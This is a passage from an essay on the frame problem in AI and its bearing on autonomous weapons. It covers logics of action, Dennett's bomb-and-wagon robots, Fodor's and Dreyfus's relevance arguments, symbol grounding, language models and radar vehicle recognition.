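In words, the property is true after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it was true already and the action did not make it false. In Brachman and Levesque's example, an object is broken after an action if someone dropped it and it was fragile, if a bomb exploded next to it, or if it was already broken and the action was not a repair.

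The targeting rules use properties of this kind, such as "this building is in military use". Suppose a designer decides that a building comes into military use when troops occupy it or store weapons in it, and goes out of military use when the last of the troops and weapons leave. The axiom then reads:

*The building is in military use after an event if and only if troops occupied it or stored weapons in it in that event, or it was in military use before and the event did not remove the last of them.*

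For example, a school is not in military use on Monday. Troops occupy it on Tuesday, so the first half of the axiom makes "in military use" true. On Wednesday artillery destroys a bridge two kilometres away. This event is on neither list, so the property stays true, although nobody wrote a rule about bridges and schools. The property becomes false on Thursday, when the troops leave with all their weapons, and stays false on Friday, when a bus of refugees arrives.

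The axiom also gives the expected ending to the Yale story. If unloading is the only action that makes "the gun is loaded" false, then the gun is still loaded after the wait, and the shot kills Fred.

*Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) explains that the number of successor state axioms grows with the number of properties, while the old list grew with the number of properties times the number of actions. The program with 100 actions and 1,000 properties now needs 1,000 successor state axioms, plus 100 axioms that state when each action is possible and a few that state that actions with different names are different. Each successor state axiom stays short as long as few actions affect each property.

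Reiter's solution depends on strong assumptions. The most important is completeness, which, according to *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024), means that a property can change only through the effects the designer listed. The designer also has to know when an action changes a property, which may be difficult if the action has more than one possible outcome, according to *Situation Calculus by Term Rewriting* (2020). For example, firing at a truck may or may not stop it.

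### Side effects and missing preconditions

The ramification problem, which came up alongside the frame problem, is how to represent the indirect effects of an action. Bombing a power station damages the station directly, but it may also stop the pumps that supply a hospital with water. This matters for a weapon's program because the ban on excessive civilian harm covers foreseeable indirect effects. Under Reiter's 1991 solution, a designer would have to list "someone bombs the power station" among the events that make "the hospital has water" false, along with every other event that could cut the power.

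In *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, Lifschitz describes a better way of handling such chains. It uses the frame default, a persistence rule that Reiter proposed in 1980. For years nobody tested this rule on a specific problem, and the Yale story made it look doubtful. Hanks and McDermott had restated their story in default logic, but Lifschitz points out that their version used a rule about abnormality, so it did not test the frame default. In 1987 researchers noticed that the programming language Prolog already worked much like default logic, and later software could apply the frame default automatically.

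By 2001 engineers had used it in a program for the Space Shuttle's Reaction Control System, which manoeuvred the shuttle in space. The program checked whether the crew could still manoeuvre after several parts had failed. Some of its rules described what flipping a switch did to the switch, and others described how the rest of the system responded, so the program could derive the indirect effects. In the same way, a designer could write one rule saying that pumps stop without power, and the program could derive which hospitals lose water.

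The qualification problem is that nobody can list every condition an action needs to succeed. McCarthy and Hayes noticed it in their example of a phone call. The phone book page with the number might be missing, someone might have inked out the entry, the caller might be blind, or the phone system might be out of order. They could always think of more obstacles, so writing each one into the rule was impractical. The duty to warn civilians before an attack raises the same difficulty. A warning normally lets people get away, but it may be in the wrong language, the phone network may be down, or some people may be too ill to move.

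McCarthy and Hayes suggested adding "normally" to the rule that dialling leads to a conversation. A program could then conclude that a conversation will probably follow unless it has information to the contrary, so it can act without a complete list of obstacles. But someone still has to supply the information that a particular obstacle is present and that it prevents the result. If the program has no rule that bedridden people cannot leave when warned, a report of forty bedridden people in a building will not change its prediction that a warning will clear it.

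### Whether the problem is solved

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the technical problem "more-or-less solved", but acknowledges that a full solution must also handle simultaneous actions, uncertain effects, continuous change and indirect effects. Gryz is less satisfied and quotes a 1996 survey by Leora Morgenstern, which found that every proposed solution had failed in at least one respect.

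The encyclopedia's conclusion seems more accurate. Gryz's main example against default logic concerns whether a German speaker from Pennsylvania was born in the United States. It shows that default rules can conflict, but nothing in it changes over time, so it is weak evidence against the frame default. The survey also predates the Space Shuttle program, which dealt with indirect effects in a complicated real device. No single formalism handles every complication equally well, but designers can now specify what an action changes without listing everything it leaves unchanged.

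Some doubt remains about how much computation the answers require. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, credits successor state axioms with solving the problem of representation and treats the inferential frame problem as a separate one. A program with 1,000 such axioms may still have to work through one for each property it carries forward, even if the last action changed only three properties. Thielscher's own formalism has axioms that update the state directly. Most symbolic AI programs do something similar in practice, changing only the stored entries that an action affects.

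### What happens when the record is out of date

A program can safely leave the rest of its stored facts unchanged only if it receives information about every relevant change. Brachman and Levesque list this among the limits of the basic situation calculus, which covers only known actions and cannot represent hidden events caused by someone else. This limit is acceptable for a robot alone with some blocks, but in a war the events that matter most are often the actions of other people, who may be trying to hide them.

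Suppose the troops in the school leave on Thursday night and no sensor or report records this. The program will continue to conclude that the school is in military use. Its reasoning is valid, because the axiom carries the old fact forward as the designer intended. The program can trace its conclusion through every recorded event back to the first record of the school, but checking this chain will not reveal an event that was never recorded. The governor recomputes its statements but has the same weakness, because it computes some of them from a map drawn before the mission.

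Researchers have extended Reiter's solution to cover what an agent knows as well as what is true, and *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* builds on that work for robots whose sensors and movements are unreliable. A program can then treat the school's status as unknown or give it a probability, but someone still has to decide how quickly confidence in an old report should fall. A report that a building is a hospital may stay accurate for years, while a report that a truck is carrying soldiers may stay accurate for an hour. A report that a soldier is fighting may be out of date within seconds if he surrenders. Limiting the length of the weapon's mission reduces the problem, but doesn't help if a record was already old at launch.

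An outdated record that lists a school as civilian will usually lead the program to hold fire, but one that lists it as a barracks may lead the program to attack children. A designer could therefore let records of military use expire after a fixed period, so that the program falls back on the presumption in article 52 that a school is civilian. Expiry would not help where the record of a protected building is missing or gives the wrong address.

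Something like this happened in Belgrade on May 7, 1999, when an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia and killed three people. CIA director George Tenet gave the official American explanation to the House intelligence committee that July. According to Tenet, the intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency, and intelligence officers had used an unsound method to locate it from its street address. Reviewers should have caught the mistake, but none of the databases they used to check the target had the correct location of the embassy, which had moved in 1996. China's government rejected this explanation.

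According to Tenet, people chose and approved the target. The old data made the check against protected sites useless, though it did not lead them to pick that building. A program running the same check on the same databases would also have found no embassy at that address. Many people in Belgrade knew where the embassy was, and a visit to the street would have confirmed it, but nothing in the databases indicated that this entry, out of thousands, needed rechecking.

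## The frame problem as a question of relevance

A logic of change lets a program work out what follows from the facts it examines, but the program still has to find the relevant ones. Many philosophers use "frame problem" to mean this problem of relevance.

### Three robots and a bomb

The philosopher Daniel Dennett explained the difficulty in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) with a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. It finds the room and the key. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 works out that pulling the wagon out will bring the battery out, and it does this before the bomb goes off. But the bomb is also on the wagon, so it comes out with the battery.

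R1 had stored the bomb's position but did not infer that the bomb would come along, because it derived only the effects it was aiming for.

The designers then build R1D1, which also derives the side effects of its plans. It proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes as R1D1 is starting to prove that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels. With enough time, R1D1 would have derived the conclusion it needed, but it had no way to reach that conclusion before the trivial ones.

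The designers give their next robot, R2D1, a method for labelling implications as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room while the bomb ticks. When they yell at it to do something, it replies that it is busy ignoring thousands of irrelevant implications, adding each one to a list as soon as it finds it. R2D1 can tell what is relevant, but it has to derive and judge each implication before it can ignore it.

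Adding axioms about relevance to a deductive program produces the same result. Dennett quotes the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who pointed out that axioms in such a system only permit more conclusions. The program would still derive the unwanted conclusions, along with statements that they are irrelevant. Dennett concluded that a robot needs a design that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows" and works with a well-chosen part of it, without going through everything to choose that part.

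People seem to manage this constantly. Dennett's example is making a midnight sandwich and pouring a beer. This takes a great deal of knowledge, such as that beer in the glass is no longer in the bottle and that the turkey moves with the plate. Nobody runs through these facts on the way to the fridge. But anyone would be surprised to find that the mayonnaise had set solid, so they must have been relying on some expectation about it.

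More knowledge would not have saved R1D1. Dennett imagines giving the robot the correct probability of every effect of its actions. It believes that the wheels will make an audible noise with probability 0.7864 and that the bomb will stay on the moving wagon with probability 0.997. It needs the belief about the bomb, but the probabilities don't show which beliefs are relevant. Some philosophers had treated the frame problem as a case of the problem of induction, which asks what justifies beliefs about the future. Dennett's example is a good reason to distinguish the two problems, since this robot's beliefs about the future are all justified and it still cannot find the one it needs in time.

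### Speed and accuracy

In *What's the Problem with the Frame Problem?*, Chow (2013) separates two questions that the story combines. The computational question is how a reasoner can limit what it examines enough to finish in time. The epistemological question is how it comes to examine mostly the right things.

A robot could answer either question without answering the other. If it picked five facts at random and then acted, it would never be late, but it would rarely consider the bomb. R2D1 sorts implications correctly but is far too slow.

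An answer to either question has to explain how people judge relevance correctly fairly often, and quickly. It doesn't have to explain perfect judgment because, as Chow notes, people don't consider everything relevant to a decision, and sometimes they couldn't. For example, the number of hairs on Caesar's head on the day he died might be relevant to next year's economy, but nobody can find it out.

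A designer cannot answer the epistemological question with a fixed list of important facts, because which facts matter depends on the circumstances. Gryz varies Dennett's story to show this. If the battery is on the floor, the robot can pick it up without caring what is on the wagon. If the temperature outside the room is −100°C, pulling out the wagon is safe because the cold would freeze the bomb, so the robot now needs to consider the temperature, which it had no reason to do before.

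### Fodor's claim that anything may matter

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that in general reasoning, any fact can bear on any other, given suitable background beliefs. In Chow's example, the result of tonight's football game seems unrelated to whether there is beer in a friend's fridge, but it becomes relevant if the friend supports one of the teams and drinks heavily whenever that team wins. Nobody could rule out the connection by looking at the two facts alone, because it depends on other beliefs.

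Fodor contrasted general reasoning with perception. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who has just measured them. The visual system draws only on its own small store of information and cannot use the measurement. Fodor called such systems "encapsulated". They have little information to search, so the relevance problem hardly arises. General reasoning cannot work this way because it would miss connections like the one between football and beer.

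In Fodor's account, a computation responds only to the form of the symbols it is working on. A belief's form does not show whether it is relevant, because relevance depends on how the belief relates to all the others. At the extreme, a program would have to check all its stored beliefs before each decision, which would take far too long. People decide quickly and fairly well, so Fodor doubted that their general reasoning was computation of this kind. He called the difficulty an engineer's version of "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Richard Samuels (2018), in *Classical Computational Models*, readily answers several other objections to modelling the mind as a symbol-manipulating program, but treats this one as a genuine concern.

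Several critics reply that Fodor's standard is too high. In *So How Does the Mind Work*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that Fodor modeled everyday thought on the achievements of science. Scientists do connect results in one field to theories in another, but a whole community has been doing this over millennia. Common sense achieves much less, so the gap between it and computer models may be an illusion. A University of Maryland dissertation, *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason*, similarly argues that Fodor's case relies on a norm of rationality that nobody could satisfy.

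These replies seem right that a machine need not consult all its beliefs before acting, since no person does. But the critics still need to explain how people, who consult only a few of their beliefs, so often consult the useful ones.

Fodor also used an invented property to attack the default assumption that things persist. A particle is a "fridgeon" at any moment when Fodor's fridge is switched on. Switching on the fridge therefore changes a property of every particle in the universe, so it is no longer true that most actions leave most things unchanged. The default works only for a vocabulary that leaves out properties like this one, and Fodor asked what principle excludes them.

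According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fridgeons cause no trouble in logic, because a designer can state the effect on all particles concisely. The puzzle is about justification, and it resembles the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction. Goodman defined "grue" to apply to green things before a certain date and to blue things after it. Every green emerald examined before that date is also grue, so the evidence seems to support "all emeralds are grue" as strongly as "all emeralds are green".

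Gryz answers that Fodor's point doesn't depend on strange properties. The location of an elementary particle is a natural property, and it changes even more often than whether the particle is a fridgeon. People ignore it because it makes no difference to anything they do. On this view the fridgeon puzzle is another case of the relevance problem, and it looks less serious for a machine with a definite job. A designer choosing predicates to fit targeting rules has a reason to leave out fridgeons, though a reasoner without a particular purpose would have a harder time finding a reason to.

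### Dreyfus's regress of contexts

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of AI, argued that a program can't settle what is relevant by first recognizing the context and then looking up what matters in it. Each context has features that identify it, but the program needs a broader context to select those features. *Cognition in Context* (Wheeler, 2008) quotes the argument at length. To pick out two dots in a picture as eyes, a program must already have recognized a face. To recognize the face, it must separate features like shape and hair from shadows and highlights, which takes a broader context, such as a domestic scene where faces are likely. To recognize the domestic scene, it must attend to the people rather than the clouds, so it must already treat the scene as social rather than meteorological.

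*Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together* (Crease, 2019) describes an example of this, a dispute between Minsky and Dreyfus about betting on horses. Minsky thought a programmer could supply a "frame", a complete set of rules for handling factors such as the horse's age, its past wins and the jockey's history. Dreyfus replied that other factors matter in some races, such as the horse's allergies or the jockey's mood. The program would need a second frame to recognize when these were relevant, and a third to recognize when to apply the second.

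Dennett was friendlier to AI than Dreyfus but had similar doubts about frames. Programs that relied on stereotyped situations did well as long as events fitted the stereotype or a variation the designer had anticipated. When something unexpected happened, the programs usually could not recover, and a designer had to patch them case by case.

Wheeler adds a point from the philosophers Terence Horgan and John Tienson. A program cannot retrieve each item from memory and then decide whether it is relevant, because that would be an exhaustive search. But it is hard to see how the program could judge an item's relevance before retrieving it.

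The regress is less threatening than it appears, because it assumes that recognizing a context always means applying a rule whose use depends on some further context. The eyes are a poor example of that dependence. Ordinary cameras now find faces without first classifying the scene as domestic, because engineers built or trained their detectors to respond directly to patterns of light and dark. The horse race is a better example, because nobody can train a detector for whatever else might matter that day.

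### Whether philosophers changed the subject

Patrick Hayes, who had described the original problem with McCarthy in 1969, dismissed Fodor's account of it. Gryz quotes him as writing in 1987 that "Fodor doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas." Logicians have largely solved the original problem, and people who call it unsolved because nobody has explained relevance are describing a different problem.

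Dennett admitted to appropriating the term "frame problem" and apologized to McCarthy and Hayes. He defended his use of it by arguing that a solution to the narrow problem may only move the difficulty to another part of the task, and that the name should then apply to the difficulty there. Hayes had called the broader problem "the whole pudding" in correspondence with Dennett.

Hayes was right about the history, and the distinction matters to anyone who reads that the frame problem has, or has not, been solved. But the relevance problem remains. Suppose R1's designers had used the best modern logic of action, with a rule that whatever is on a wagon moves with it. If asked where the bomb would be after the move, the program would have answered correctly without any frame axioms. But in the story nobody asks, and the logic does not identify this as the question to ask.

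### Letting sleeping dogs lie

Drew McDermott, another AI researcher, thought working programs already avoided the computational difficulty by updating only the entries that an action affects, which he called the "sleeping dog" strategy. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a robot that takes a teacup out of a cupboard updates the location of the cup and the contents of the cupboard, but doesn't check whether its records of the room temperature or the colour of the teapot are still correct.

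This works well unless there is a spoon in the cup. The robot's record will then place the spoon in the cupboard when it is in the robot's hand. A designer can fix this with a rule that contents move with their container, much like the rule R1 needed, but the designer must first anticipate the problem.

Fodor replied that the strategy is "empty" until someone decides what counts as a fact for the purpose at hand. In existing programs the programmer decides this case by case, and Fodor saw no principle behind the decisions. Chow agrees and applies the point to successful AI programs in general. Their success shows that programmers can tell which information matters to a task, but does not explain how they do so.

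For a theory of the mind, this is a serious gap. It matters less to an engineer, who can rely on human judgement without a theory of it, provided the designers can foresee the situations the machine will meet. According to Wheeler, many critics think AI researchers have mostly got by this way, by working on restricted problems where someone can list every context and relevant factor in advance. In situations the designers did not foresee, the machine cannot draw on their judgement.

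### People also miss things

Humans would fail a strict version of the test. A chess novice overlooks consequences of rules they know. Dennett describes people who think through how to move a piano, or even rehearse it, and then get stuck on an obstacle they could easily have foreseen. He suggests that if people rarely paint themselves into corners, this may be less because they plan well than because they remember stories about fools who did, and check often as they work.

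This is a good answer to Fodor's demand, as Wheeler describes it, that a robot be completely confident it has not overlooked something important. No person could meet that demand. But Chow points out that people's successes still need explaining. People judge relevance correctly too often for it to be luck, and Fodor offered as evidence "our not all being dead". Even if their method sometimes fails, someone who wants to build a machine with the same success rate has to know what it is.

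Samuels has proposed that the method consists of heuristics, rules of thumb that often pick out a good part of the relevant information. The comparison is with web search engines, which use an index to cover billions of pages in a fraction of a second, so a system can be fast even when its store of information is large. But search engines rank results by relevance to a query that a person has typed in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, an engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but the mystery is how anyone works out that bananas and mandolins matter to the task.

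Fodor also objected that a reasoner must choose which heuristic to use, and that this choice depends on what is relevant, so the same problem recurs one level higher. Chow, who is otherwise critical of the appeal to heuristics, rejects this argument. A few surface features can trigger a heuristic, or it can be built into how the system works, so that nothing has to choose it. Such a heuristic will sometimes misfire, but there is no regress. The same answer works against much of Dreyfus's argument, since a chain of contexts can end in an automatic response that needs no further context.

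In Chow's own view, people do not fully solve the epistemological problem. They avoid the worst of it because the mind organizes knowledge in a way that guides them towards what is relevant.

### A rule for when to stop

The theory of bounded rationality, which began with the economist Herbert Simon in the 1950s, offers a direct answer to Hamlet's problem. It studies how to decide well with limited time and information. Thinking has a cost, so a reasoner should continue only while more thought is worth more than it costs. If *p* is the probability that a further check will change the decision, *V* is how much better the changed decision would be, and *c* is the cost of the delay, the rule is:

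*Continue if p × V > c*

Suppose R1 is about to pull the wagon and could first work out what will happen to the other things on it. There is a 10 percent chance that this check will change its decision, and the change would be worth 50. The check therefore gains 0.10 × 50 = 5 on average. If the delay loses 2, R1 should do the check. If the chance were only 1 percent, the check would gain 0.5 on average and R1 should skip it. The break-even chance is 4 percent, since 0.04 × 50 = 2.

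With this rule, R1D1 would not have wasted time on the colour of the walls. It could also have decided when to act without being certain that it had considered everything. The rule seems sound as a description of what a reasoner with limited time should do.

But the rule needs the 10 percent as an input, and estimating a check's chance of changing a decision already requires judging how relevant the check is. R1 in the story did not treat the other things on the wagon as relevant, so it would have put the chance near zero and gone ahead. Estimating the chance for every possible check would bring back R2D1's problem. If there are 1,000 possible checks and making each estimate loses 0.01 in value, the total loss is 10, twice what the one useful check is worth.

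A defender could answer that the estimate comes from experience and takes no time to work out. Suppose the robot has pulled wagons out of rooms 100 times, and thinking about the load changed its plan once. The chance that the check will change its plan is then 1 percent, so it should skip the check. But suppose also that 10 of those rooms contained something dangerous, including the one where the plan changed. Among those 10 cases, the chance is 10 percent, and the robot should do the check. The same record supports both answers, and to choose between them, the robot has to know that the danger in the room matters more than the fact that it is pulling a wagon.

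Wheeler puts the general objection as a dilemma. If a reasoner uses different shortcuts in different contexts, it must judge what is relevant to know when to use them. If it applies them the same way everywhere, there is no reason to expect the information they leave out to be irrelevant. Chow makes a similar complaint about "satisficing", Simon's term for stopping at the first answer that is good enough. Saying that people satisfice does not explain how they set the standard or recognize when they have met it.

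Evolution or training could supply shortcuts that usually leave out only what is irrelevant, without the reasoner ever judging relevance. Such shortcuts would escape Wheeler's dilemma in familiar surroundings, but in unfamiliar ones they might leave out something that matters.

### Machines that do not reason over sentences

Dreyfus thought the whole problem came from a mistaken picture of intelligence. AI researchers had designed machines that store facts as separate sentences without context and then have to work out which ones apply. Gryz compares the problem to the phases of Venus, which puzzled astronomers for centuries until they stopped placing the Earth at the centre. Drawing on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, Dreyfus argued that people never have to add relevance to neutral facts. For example, they hear a motorcycle directly, without first hearing a noise and then interpreting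 it. In his view, people cope through skill, or knowing how to do things, which no collection of facts can replace.

Wheeler largely accepts this diagnosis but considers it incomplete until someone shows how a machine could work that way. One of his examples is Barbara Webb's robot model of a female cricket, which finds a mate by following the male's song. The eardrum nearer the sound vibrates more strongly, and the cricket moves towards that side. The nerve cells that connect its ears to its movement respond properly only to the rhythm of the right song. Other sounds do not set off the movement, so the cricket never has to sort relevant sounds from irrelevant ones.

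Wheeler distinguishes between acting well within a context and adapting to new contexts when there is no limit on what they might be. Specialized mechanisms, like the one a cricket uses to follow one song, may be enough for the first, but Wheeler admits that it is still a mystery how any collection of them could achieve the second. Dreyfus made a similar criticism of the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose robots responded only to fixed features of their surroundings.

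Wheeler suggests that a system could adapt to new contexts using networks whose parts continually change how the other parts work. In one such network, called a "GasNet", simulated neurons release a virtual gas that spreads and alters how nearby neurons respond. GasNets had controlled robots in simple tasks such as homing in on a target, but Wheeler concedes that the evidence was far from decisive. Dreyfus preferred the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's model of the brain, in which each experience reshapes the patterns of activity that later events can trigger. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that Dreyfus never explained how people work out what is relevant when their familiarity with the world is not enough.

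These proposals support the claim that the computational problem arises partly from one kind of design. A cricket has no database, so it does not need to search one. The proposals give much less support to the claim that the epistemological problem also disappears. Evolution fitted the cricket's nerve cells to the relevant song, and if that song were different, the same cells would ignore it.

### Specialists and a shared workspace

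In 2005, Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars proposed that the brain determines what is relevant without a central process that reviews everything. Their proposal builds on Baars's global workspace theory, which describes the mind as many specialist processes working in parallel. One specialist's output can enter a shared workspace, where all the others can use it and any of them may respond. If R1 had worked this way, its plan to move the wagon would have gone to every specialist at once. The specialist for explosives might have reacted to the bomb while the one for wall colours did nothing.

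This could also explain how facts from distant subjects get connected. News of a football result might prompt a memory of the friend's drinking habits, which might then prompt a thought about the fridge, even though no single specialist covers both football and beer.

*Global workspace beats frame problem* (Conscious Entities, 2010) objects that Shanahan and Baars underrate the task by treating it as a search through a very large number of sentences, when the number is infinite because a robot could deduce endless trivial things about a wagon's wheels. This objection is not very strong. A robot stores a finite number of facts, even if their implications are infinite, and a specialist process need not derive an implication until something prompts it to.

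It is harder to explain where the specialists get their sensitivity. If one responds to bombs on wagons, then evolution, learning or a designer must have made it treat them as important. The workspace also holds only a little at a time, so something has to select which contribution enters it. The philosopher Ronald de Sousa has suggested that emotions make this kind of selection by quickly directing attention to what matters in a situation. Seager's *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism* develops the idea. Fear would have helped R1 if something had made it afraid of the bomb rather than the wagon.

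### Neural networks and language models

An artificial neural network learns from examples by adjusting numerical weights and need not store any facts as sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that some writers, including Samuels, can be read as showing that the frame problem arises even for such networks. Wheeler likewise holds that both symbolic programs and most neural networks of the time had avoided the problem only by working in restricted worlds.

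Language models are a much stronger test, because people ask them about almost anything. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how they handle context. A model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. A mechanism called attention then repeatedly updates each token's numbers with information from other tokens, giving more weight to those that are more relevant in context. In the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy", this allows a model to connect "it" with the class. Training on huge amounts of text produced the weights that make this connection, so no programmer had to write a rule for that sentence.

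This is a practical answer to the computational question. A model processes all the text in its context, but each comparison between tokens is a quick calculation, and a computer can run many of them at once. What the model learned in training is spread across its weights, so it does not have to search a list of stored facts for the relevant ones.

It also counts against the strongest reading of Fodor's argument, that no computer could find what is relevant across an open range of subjects. According to Millière and Buckner, leading models have matched or exceeded human performance on tests of graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and programming. They could hardly have done this without using the relevant information on most of the questions. A follower of Fodor could say that the argument was only about programs that apply formal rules to sentence-like symbols. But that would largely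 concede Dreyfus's point that the difficulty comes from one way of building machines.

The epistemological question is still open, because attention gives weight to whatever was useful in training, which may not be what matters in a new case. Millière and Buckner describe models that solved advanced mathematical problems but failed on variations of trick questions, such as whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. Critics take such failures as a sign that models are too sensitive to irrelevant features of a task. Most of the studies behind this criticism date from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about what current models get wrong, but they show that a system can be fast and well informed and still give weight to the wrong things, as one would expect from Chow's distinction.

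People make errors of this kind too. They are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they find its conclusion believable, and Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which language models showed the same bias. Research on the inner workings of models suggests that a model can learn a general procedure for judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but that its knowledge of the world can override this procedure when the conclusion conflicts with that knowledge.

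## The representation problem

An autonomous weapon starts with sensor readings, not with words people have already written, as a language model does. Its program must turn these readings into facts about people and objects before it can work out which facts are relevant. Klincewicz (2015), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security*, called this the representation problem. Klincewicz states it in only a few paragraphs, after a reviewer pressed for them.

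Klincewicz observes that the robots in Dennett's story start with part of the problem solved. Their command to pull out the wagon contains the symbol "wagon", and the story assumes that this symbol refers to the wagon in the room. A real robot has to work out what its symbols refer to, which is especially hard in a city where militants dress as civilians. Klincewicz finds the same assumption in Arkin's simulated convoy mission, where the drone has already "discriminated" the convoy and the taxi is "clearly identifiable".

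The representation problem has three parts. The first is grounding, or what makes a symbol such as "combatant" refer to anything. The second is recognition, or whether the machine applies the label to the right people. The third is that many legal rules depend on facts no sensor can show directly, such as whether someone means to surrender.

### What makes a symbol refer to something

A programmer could rename any symbol in Arkin's governor without changing its decisions, because the program handles symbols only by their shape. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the meanings of such symbols could belong to the system itself and not just to the people who read them.

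Harnad's main example is someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more Chinese words. A person who already speaks another language might eventually work out the meanings, as codebreakers do, by drawing on that language and on knowledge of the world. Someone with no first language could not, and Harnad thought a purely symbolic program was in that position. Extra definitions would not help, because a targeting program could define "combatant" in terms of "armed forces", and "armed forces" in terms of "command", without connecting any of these words to a person.

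Harnad proposed building meaning up from the senses. The system would first form "iconic" representations, close copies of its sensor input that let it judge how alike two horses look. It would then form "categorical" representations, which keep only the features that separate horses from things easily mistaken for them, such as donkeys. A neural network could learn these features from examples with feedback, and the name "horse" would attach to them. Once some names are grounded, the system can combine them. Someone who can recognize horses and stripes and reads that a zebra is a horse with stripes could identify a zebra on first seeing one.

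A weapon's program could recognize a "tracked vehicle with a gun turret" because tracks and turrets are visible. "Combatant" is harder because membership of an armed force cannot be seen directly. A uniform is good evidence of membership, but people can take uniforms off.

Harnad also regarded the frame problem as a symptom of missing grounding. A program might describe a scene intelligently yet not "know" that a phone is still there after someone hangs up and leaves the room. This diagnosis seems wrong for the frame problem in logic, because Reiter's axioms give the right answer about the phone even if every symbol in them is meaningless to the machine. Grounding helps in a different way, by letting a program whose symbols are connected to a camera check whether the phone is still there.

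### Networks trained on text and images

Neural networks compute with vectors, which are lists of numbers, rather than with symbols that a programmer typed in. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that the question of how symbols get their meaning also arises for these numbers. They discuss a thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which a superintelligent octopus taps an undersea cable between two castaways. It learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and starts replying in their place. Its replies may look sensible, but it has never come across a coconut or a tree, so one might conclude that only the castaways give the messages any meaning.

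Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five connections that researchers call grounding: from a word to the thing it is about, to sensory images and movements, to other words, to a conversation partner's use of it, and to stored facts. They argue that only the connection to the thing itself, which they call referential grounding, solves the problem, because the other four connect one representation to another. They object to Harnad's proposal for the same reason, since linking the word "tank" to an internal image of a tank does not explain what makes the image about tanks.

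In their account, referential grounding has two requirements. The internal state must be causally connected to the thing in a way that carries information about it, and a history of selection or learning must have given the state the function of carrying that information. Smoke carries information about fire but does not have that function, so it cannot misrepresent fire. Evolution selected certain nerve cells in the visual system for responding to edges, so a cell that responds when there is no edge is in error.

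On this view, even a model trained only on text can have grounded states. The people who wrote the text link it causally to the world, just as most people can talk about enriched uranium without having been near any. Further training with human feedback can supply the required history if it rewards the model for true answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that training on images is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. They imagine a network trained on complete recordings of everything millions of people have seen, heard and done. It would learn how sights, sounds and movements go together, but it would still be predicting the next piece of a recording, just as a language model predicts the next piece of text.

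*Meaning and understanding in large language models* questions what this kind of grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, go further and deny that language models solve the problem at all. They argue that the models get around it by using text written by people who had already connected words to the world through perception, action and social practice. They say the same of robots and systems with cameras, which process digital records of sensor data and lack human experience. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, takes a middle position, arguing that a model may refer to things in a derivative way, through patterns that human practice has left in language, but not as people do.

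The objection is weaker for cameras than for text. A camera's signal changes when a truck drives into view, whether or not anyone has described the truck, so the system has its own causal link to the truck. Human brains also work on signals from sense organs. Floridi and colleagues could reply that human meaning also requires experience and membership of a community whose members can demand reasons from one another. A weapon has neither, which matters for deciding who is responsible for a strike, but this does not imply that the weapon will mistake a truck for a tank.

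### Whether a weapon needs meaning

A weapon probably doesn't need meaning in the philosophers' sense to follow targeting rules. If its program applied the label "combatant" to all combatants and nobody else, wherever its users sent it, giving the label intrinsic meaning would not make civilians any safer. Harnad makes a similar concession in a footnote, saying that grounding is strictly a problem for theories of the mind and not for AI in general, though robotics and machine vision might perform better with it.

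Giving the weapon's internal states meaning would not make it accurate either. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a state can represent something while often being wrong about it. A prey animal may react to many harmless movements as if they were predators, because a false alarm does it little harm and a missed predator may kill it. A weapon's "combatant" state could be grounded in the same way and still often lead it to fire at civilians.

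Theories of representation give a reason to distrust simple correlation. Millière and Buckner give the example of a frog whose nerve cells respond to flies and occasionally to bees. If the cells' activity meant whatever caused it, it would mean "fly or bee", and the frog could never be wrong. Some standard outside the correlation has to determine what counts as an error. Evolution supplies that standard for the frog, and the law supplies it for a weapon.

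Millière and Buckner also describe a two-part check on whether a network represents a feature. Researchers test whether the network's internal state carries information about the feature, then change that information to see whether the output changes as expected. A network can label every test image correctly and still fail this check, because it may be relying on something that happened to appear alongside the target. Its labels will then be wrong when that thing changes. A weapon therefore needs labels that depend on the target itself and remain reliable in the places where people use the weapon.

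### Recognizing military vehicles

Much of the published work on military target recognition uses synthetic aperture radar, which can produce images of the ground day or night and in any weather. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) divides the task into detection, which finds possible targets in a large image, and classification, which decides what each one is. The figures below are for classifying vehicles that have already been detected.

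For more than 25 years, the main test of vehicle recognition in radar images has been MSTAR, a set of images of ten types of military vehicle. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a modern network on MSTAR and reached 99.1 percent accuracy. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, leaving only a thin frame of ground, and trained the network again. It still classified 73.3 percent of the images correctly, compared with the 10 percent expected from guessing.

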